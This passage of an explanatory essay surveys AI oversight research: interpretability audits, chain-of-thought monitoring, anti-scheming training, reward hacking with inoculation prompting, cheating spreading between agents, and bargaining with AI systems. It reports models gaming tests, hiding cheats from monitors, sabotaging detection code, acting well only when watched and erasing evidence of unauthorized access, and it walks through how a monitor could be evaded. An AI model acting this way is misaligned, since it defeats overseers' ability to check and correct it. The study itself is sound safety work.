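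In the three most successful set-ups, another AI model wrote varied prompts for the model under investigation, and nobody examined that model's internals. Tools for reading or changing activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models. On the models trained hardest not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

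The auditor was responsible for some of this failure. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was writing code to pass specific tests. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A more capable auditor might make better use of such clues, but it might also think of better prompts.

The results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits that used only prompting succeeded much more often on models that mentioned their planted bias more readily. Interpretability should have its greatest advantage on models that reveal nothing about their planted behaviour in conversation. AuditBench's hardest models come closest to this, but no tool of any kind raised the success rate on them by more than about two percentage points.

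### Faults that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviour that arises by itself. For example, Google's model Gemma misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

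They then asked AI predictors whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a similar tool that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For changes that did affect behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output identified the cause in 0.6 per cent of cases.

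This test excludes methods that alter activations, because a predictor that could alter them could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. But outside the test, a developer can also run the experiment. A full investigation by editing prompts cost $1 to $2, which is hard to beat with an elaborate tool when the question is already clear.

Interpretability has done better in real audits, where researchers often don't know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained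 access it was not supposed to have and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases show the tool can point researchers to real problems, but developers chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many problems the tool missed.

### When a description is readable but wrong

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented its tool as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld object that training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. A library's shelf mark similarly leads to one book without revealing what the book is about.

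*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started one autoencoder off with implausible claims. By the end of training, it recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims about the text a model was reading, and longer training did not make them rarer. They recommend relying on themes that recur across several tokens and confirming important findings by another method.

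A description of a model's beliefs is harder to check than a description of its text. On 10 of 16 standard tests, the tool suggested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers made test questions more realistic, the signs of suspicion generally became rarer, as expected if the tool detects suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that the tool may be detecting only how artificial the questions look. Detecting either would help people design tests, but only suspicion would show that a model might be behaving well only because it thinks it is being tested.

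Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another AI reward accurate claims late in training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as it got better at rebuilding activations. Better scores on the training objective are therefore weak evidence of a better auditing tool.

### From complete understanding to useful tools

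Doubts about interpretability predate these results. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways it might make AI safer and argued that other methods would usually serve better. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave up his earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agreed that a deceptive model can fake its answers, and that faking its internal processing seems harder. But he thought people were holding behavioural tests to a standard of reliability that interpretability could not meet either. Interpretability tools leave errors, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it.

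Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and an audit would find half of such aims and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5 per cent.

If a behavioural test would find 80 per cent of hidden aims, and its failures are unrelated to the audit's, a clean result from both lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 1 per cent. Combining the two is close to Nanda's position, which is to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

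His team at Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to specific safety problems, and would judge methods by their performance on measurable tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and been disappointed. It had expected probes built on their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

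The team's example of good work was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations during the tests. This made the model less likely to treat them as tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The method was simple and required very little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

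Some researchers replied that judging research by its expected payoff steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Newton could hardly have justified his work on motion by its uses over the next ten years. Google DeepMind had called for fewer people to pursue ambitious work, not for that work to stop. New methods have also appeared since. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported early results from an improved technique for reading the concepts a model uses in the intermediate steps of its reasoning.

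But on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team has moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding models towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. Both reasons make it more important to look inside models. Both of these leading teams now treat interpretability more as a set of tools than as a complete solution to opacity.

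### Models simple enough to read

A problem-dissolving strategy would avoid opaque models altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). If an explanation of an opaque model is right nine times in ten, she argued, it is wrong one time in ten, and the person affected cannot tell which case is theirs. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for

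- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Anyone can read the rules and object to them, for instance because they treat young men differently from young women.

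This works because age and previous offences already mean something to people. A model receives a photograph or a paragraph as thousands of numbers that mean little individually, and nobody has found a short list of rules for translating French. Google DeepMind saw some progress on large models that are interpretable by construction, but no sign that they would become cheap enough to compete with the most capable models, so the approach is still too expensive for general-purpose AI.

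Developers can sometimes use an opaque model to build a system that people can understand. For example, a bank could ask an opaque model to write a short lending program, have its staff read and test the program, and then use only that program to judge applicants. This is possible whenever a program that people can read is good enough for the job.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project (November 2026), about 45 per cent of them came with proof code that a computer can check.

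Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a machine can check it. Someone states a theorem in Lean, and an AI model writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This check is mechanical, even when finding the proof takes an enormous search, and it catches both sign errors and deliberate tricks. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel and understand the theorem's statement, but they don't need to know anything about the model or its aims.

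This is an asymmetric strategy, and in one respect it is better than debate between AI systems, because it has no human judge to mislead. A more capable model finds more proofs, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid step unless the kernel has a flaw.

The kernel does not check whether the statement expresses what people meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A mathematician who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one they intended, and the model may prove it correctly. Someone has to read the statement carefully, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

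The same difficulty is greater in software. Programmers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, and Anthropic reports that language models are making this feasible on a much larger scale. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the returned list be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the list to contain the original items, which is enough for sorting.

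No such addition completes a specification for giving good medical advice, or for running a company without misleading its customers. A hospital could prove that a program never sends patients' records outside its network, but not that the program's diagnoses are wise. If developers specify an approximation instead, a capable model may follow the wording but not the intent, as in the shutdown example, where each new penalty left another loophole.

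A checked proof also gives no information about what the model will do next. That hardly matters if the model only produces proofs and nobody uses one until the kernel has accepted it. But if the model can also send emails and make payments, developers need to limit its access or look for signs of trouble, including signs inside the model.

### Experiments that could decide it

A fair test of interpretability would use faults that arose by accident, like the one that made Claude answer in Russian. Developers could save a copy of the model before repairing each fault, and mix these copies with versions that have no known fault. Some auditors would have access to the model's internals, while others could only prompt it, and both groups would have the same time and money. AuditBench had no fault-free models and allowed ten guesses, so it could not measure false alarms, which could lead a developer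 to delay a release unnecessarily.

If prompting alone found half of the faults and access to internals raised this to 65 per cent, the experiment would need about 170 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few developers have that many documented faults, so several would have to pool them. The most informative cases would be models that write down little of their reasoning. If access to internals made no difference even for those models, developers would do better to spend the money on behavioural tests and on limiting what models can do.

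Researchers still need to measure how often the formal statements in machine-checked work differ from what people wanted. Mathematicians could compare the statements in OpenAI's proof code with the original problems before reading any of the proofs. For software, paid attackers could try to break programs that meet their formal specifications and record how many successful attacks exploit something the specification left out.

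## Is oversight the best answer to deceptive AI systems?

People or other AI systems can oversee a model by auditing its internals, reading what it writes while it works, and checking what it has done. The argument for all three is that a hidden aim usually does harm only while it stays hidden. If a model slips flawed data into its successor's training set, someone who notices in time can remove the data without knowing where the model's aim came from.

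The main alternative to oversight is to remove a model's reasons to deceive. That requires knowing those reasons, and developers know only some of them.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a second AI system can read this text and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, have the model try again or investigate. Models have often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. Some wrote "Let's hack" when they were about to cheat, and one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

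When models reveal their plans in their written reasoning, it is partly out of habit, which could change. Korbak and colleagues put more weight on a second reason, that models need to write down intermediate results to work through complicated plans. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a later layer can send its results back to an earlier one only by writing something down for the model to read. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer does one step, and a plan takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the last. The model has to go through its layers at least ten times, writing in between, so a complicated plan leaves traces in the text. However, people may not understand those traces, and some harmful acts, such as leaving a bad result out of a report, need little planning.

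Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, developers have mostly rewarded the final answer and ignored the reasoning. The model therefore gains little by making its reasoning look innocent. Rewarding the reasoning for being short or inoffensive could change this. Much longer training could also make the reasoning drift from ordinary English, and new designs may let models reason without writing anything down.

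In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made a monitor's verdict part of a model's reward. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it meant to. Developers can use a monitor to discover cheating, but the monitor may stop working if they train the model to satisfy it.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day, ten of which involve serious deception. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms along with the nine real cases. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may be tolerable where the developer can easily have the model redo every flagged task.

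### Keeping the reasoning informative

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make reasoning more useful to a monitor even when no one is aiming for this, though the gains often level off or reverse as training continues. Monitoring also worked less well on harder tasks, which fits poorly with the argument from necessity, since that argument implies that reasoning should reveal the most on hard tasks.

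Developers may be able to train for informative reasoning directly. In the method of Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a model responds to the same prompt x several times, producing n pieces of reasoning z and n outputs o. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, each pair earns

ln P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln [(1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ)],

where P is the probability of an output after the prompt and a given piece of reasoning. Suppose a model tries a task four times and deletes a file on one of them. If the deletion has a probability of 90 per cent after that attempt's reasoning and 10 per cent after each of the others, the average is 30 per cent and the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the deletion is equally likely after all four, the reasoning gave no warning and scores 0. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to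 fool.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming and hide the cheating from a monitor. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 per cent of the cheats, up from 1.4 per cent, and wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the other answers. That is a large recovery, but the monitor still missed most of the cheats.

Models that can solve hard problems without writing anything down are a bigger difficulty for monitoring, and Anthropic's interpretability team has said that this is becoming more common. Training may get such a model to write out its reasoning anyway, but monitoring then depends on a habit that the model could drop and still solve the problem.

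### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an attempt to train scheming out of models. A model schemes if it secretly pursues its own aim while appearing to do as people ask. The researchers trained models to read and reason about a set of principles against scheming before acting, then counted covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. EA Crux Project's *Scheming* gives the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 as 13 per cent before training and 0.4 per cent afterwards, which fits the thirtyfold fall Quartz reported.

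The training did less to reduce everyday dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code. According to AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, deception in realistic chats fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. The Decoder adds that models sometimes quoted the principles correctly but broke them, or misquoted them to justify what they were doing.

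The training also made models more likely to write that they were probably in a test. When the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they added them, covert actions became rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore be good behaviour under observation. Suppose a trained model acts covertly 0.1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 per cent of the time when it does not. If it suspects 94 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is

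0.94 × 0.1% + 0.06 × 5% ≈ 0.4%,

although the rate in real use, where it suspects nothing, is 5 per cent.

Later evidence on how much test recognition matters is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two more reassuring studies. One found that such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour, and the other found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Tests could even exaggerate the danger, since *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some apparent scheming to models giving researchers what they seem to want.

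More realistic tests will help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that people probably do not yet give models the most dangerous tasks. A model asked to run a power station could therefore reasonably guess that the station is simulated. This is a reason to monitor models during real work as well as test them beforehand. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched, constant monitoring is an effective remedy while it lasts.

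### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Some deception may begin with badly designed training tasks. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its side effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

1. They taught a model several ways to cheat on programming tests, either through invented documents or in its prompt. One trick stops the program before any test has run and reports success. Another returns an object that claims to be equal to everything, so that every comparison passes.
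2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where these tricks worked, and it learned to use them.
3. They tested the model on matters that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.

The model had begun to misbehave much more widely. It pretended to have good aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked for help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. They had not trained it to do any of this. It probably happened because the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat brought out the rest.

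The researchers then repeated the training with a line added to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The technique works a little like the rules of poker, which let people bluff without becoming liars in the rest of their lives.

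Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and the principle of targeting favours this remedy because it acts on the faulty tests. However, finding every fault is hard. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), built a set of tasks that they thought no single trick could beat, but one of their models replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

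### Does inoculation work elsewhere?

Three groups have since trained openly available models to cheat. Jose and Stastny reproduced both of Anthropic's main results in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), with five training runs per version of the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom had less success in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). One of their most misaligned models framed a colleague for breaking financial rules in 65 per cent of trials, but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4 per cent. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehaviour beyond the cheating.

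| Study | Models | Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat | Effect of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | An Anthropic model | Strong | Reduced it by 75 to 90 per cent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Clear | Reduced it to about the level of models that never cheated |
| Golechha and colleagues | Four Olmo and GPT-OSS models | Inconsistent | No clear benefit |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Almost none | Not tested |

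The third result is weak evidence against inoculation, because Golechha and colleagues tried each prompt only once, on their smallest model. The last row of the table is more informative. Yudelson and Ivanov even told their models during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, unsafe AI. This should have strengthened the link between cheating and bad character, but it made almost no difference. Unlike the other groups, they had not described the tricks to the models beforehand. They suggest that reading about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, the danger depends on details of training that differ between companies.

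Golechha and colleagues also noticed that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, seemed to produce models that cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. They saw this in only a few runs, but it suggests that developers could make a model's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring even without rewarding or punishing that reasoning.

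Inoculation may also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt explaining that this was its job. The model seemed fine without the prompt, but with it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions about 12 per cent of the time. The rate was about 22 per cent when the model had trained on another model's wrong answers instead of its own.

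In another experiment, the researchers trained models on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. When asked for its name in the format used in training, a model trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models gave that answer at most 1 per cent of the time. But the rate was close to 100 per cent when the question came with the inoculation prompt used in training, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the "Hitler" answer.

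Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden triggers after two other common repairs, which were mixing harmless examples into the training data and training the model on such examples afterwards. A developer who uses any of these methods still needs to monitor the model in use, because tests may not contain the trigger.

Asking a model for its views is a poor substitute for oversight. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then praised reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against their 0.25 to 0.36.

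### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up cheating without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and report any task they could not complete. Most agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

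Seven per cent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that next saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. The code the reviewer rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would stop the cheating from spreading.

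Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Some of the results favour acting on the cause. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut copying from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, though only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna. Behaviour also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation.

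The habit of cheating mostly stayed within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore be a simple precaution.

These agents broke a rule in plain view of their teammates, which is not the same as deceiving people. The experiments also provide little evidence about tasks that an agent can complete honestly. But they show that an overseer who catches one agent has not necessarily protected the rest of the team.

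### Bargaining with AI systems

A future AI system might have a stronger reason to deceive people, because they would replace it if they knew its aims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers systems that make long-term plans and are at least as capable as people. If a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system then has a reason to resist and people have a reason to strike first, which puts both in a prisoner's dilemma.

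Salib and Goldstein would give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. A single promise of peace would be worthless, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. Small trades would work better, because each one would leave both sides better off and with more to lose from a conflict. A system might, for example, supply a cancer drug in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well, because it mostly benefits one side at the other's expense and people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems became more capable.

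Whether trade would be enough depends partly on how long it is likely to last. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to the system and has a 95 per cent chance of continuing each year. Its expected value is then 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. If seizing control would be worth 30 and a failed attempt would be worth nothing, the system does better by trading unless its chance of success is above two in three. But if the system has an even chance of being replaced each year, trade is worth only 2, and an attempt is the better choice at any chance above one in fifteen. AI companies now replace their models within months, so they would have to offer much more stability for trade to be enough.

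A system's chance of success would also grow with its abilities, and the property it earned could help it succeed. Salib and Goldstein reply that the gains from trade would become enormous. They also argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI were better at everything, because the AI would gain most by spending its time where its advantage was greatest. But this does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, since the land and electricity that support a worker might be worth more to the AI than the work. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not solve every problem, and they consider imposing legal duties on AI systems too.

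Contracts create their own reasons to deceive, since a seller can gain by hiding a drug's side effects. Buyers would need inspectors and courts, so bargaining would still require oversight. But it would change what people have to check, and testing a drug may be easier than discovering an AI system's aims.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares has argued that training an AI not to think deceptively may fail because of what he calls deep deceptiveness. He illustrates it with a deliberately fanciful story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought of avoiding its operators' checks. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays, but it cannot think about the reason, which is that the operators are reading them. It treats the delay as an ordinary technical obstacle and restates it as an abstract search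 problem. The solution it finds is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday, which avoids a careful review without the AI having a thought that its training forbade.

Every step uses a skill that the AI needs for honest work, so its developers cannot train those skills away. Soares thinks the underlying problem is that misleading the operators really would help the AI with its task, and a system that is good at finding useful facts will tend to find this one. The argument resembles the one about forbidden plans for avoiding shutdown, but this one does not depend on anyone overlooking a particular plan.

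A simpler version has already happened in a computer simulation. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a forum post, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried in 2000 to keep simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms could recognise the test environment and stopped replicating while they were in it. They had no thoughts to monitor. Noticing when the unwanted change was starting, and then stopping it, finally worked.

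Soares's argument therefore counts more against monitors that look for suspicious reasoning than against oversight of results. In his story, someone could still notice that long instructions were getting through with little review.

The argument also counts against some of the alternatives. Inoculation may change what a model learns about its own character, but misleading the operators would be just as useful as before. A bargain could make open conflict less attractive, but the AI in the story is not in conflict with anyone and only wants a faster laboratory. Its developers could remove that reason to deceive by speeding up the reviews, but other tasks would give it other reasons. Soares sees two solutions, which are to build an AI for which deception would not be useful, or to understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless steps are combining into a deceptive plan. The first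 is realistic for narrow jobs, such as writing proofs for a mechanical checker, but nobody knows how to do it for an agent with wide responsibilities.

None of this shows how soon the problem will arise. Soares offers an argument and a story, not an experiment. For now, much of the misbehaviour researchers find is far less subtle. For example, one of Yudelson and Ivanov's models often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating.

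### What developers could measure

The results of the anti-scheming training would be much more convincing with figures from real use. With users' permission, reviewers could check a random sample of a model's ordinary work against its reports of that work. If they checked 3,000 tasks and found no deception, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 0.1 per cent, assuming they would have recognised any deception. That would show whether the fall to 0.4 per cent was real. The check could not rule out rare disasters, because a rate of 0.1 per cent across ten million tasks a day would still mean 10,000 cases of deception daily.

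For monitoring, the most important measurement is what models can do without writing down their reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers must show that their models cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning before they rely on reading it. They could give each new model difficult sabotage tasks in a sealed environment, with written reasoning switched off. If the model succeeded, a harmless-looking chain of thought would no longer be good evidence of safety.

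Developers could also compare oversight with removal directly. They could train copies of one large model on the same coding tasks, some with the faulty tests left in, some with inoculation prompts and some with repaired tests, and have the same monitor read all their outputs. They would then test for wider misbehaviour, using prompts that resemble the training and prompts that do not. If repairing the tests prevented nearly all of it, developers should spend their next million dollars on better tests. If the misbehaviour appeared in every group, they would have to depend mainly on oversight until they understood why.
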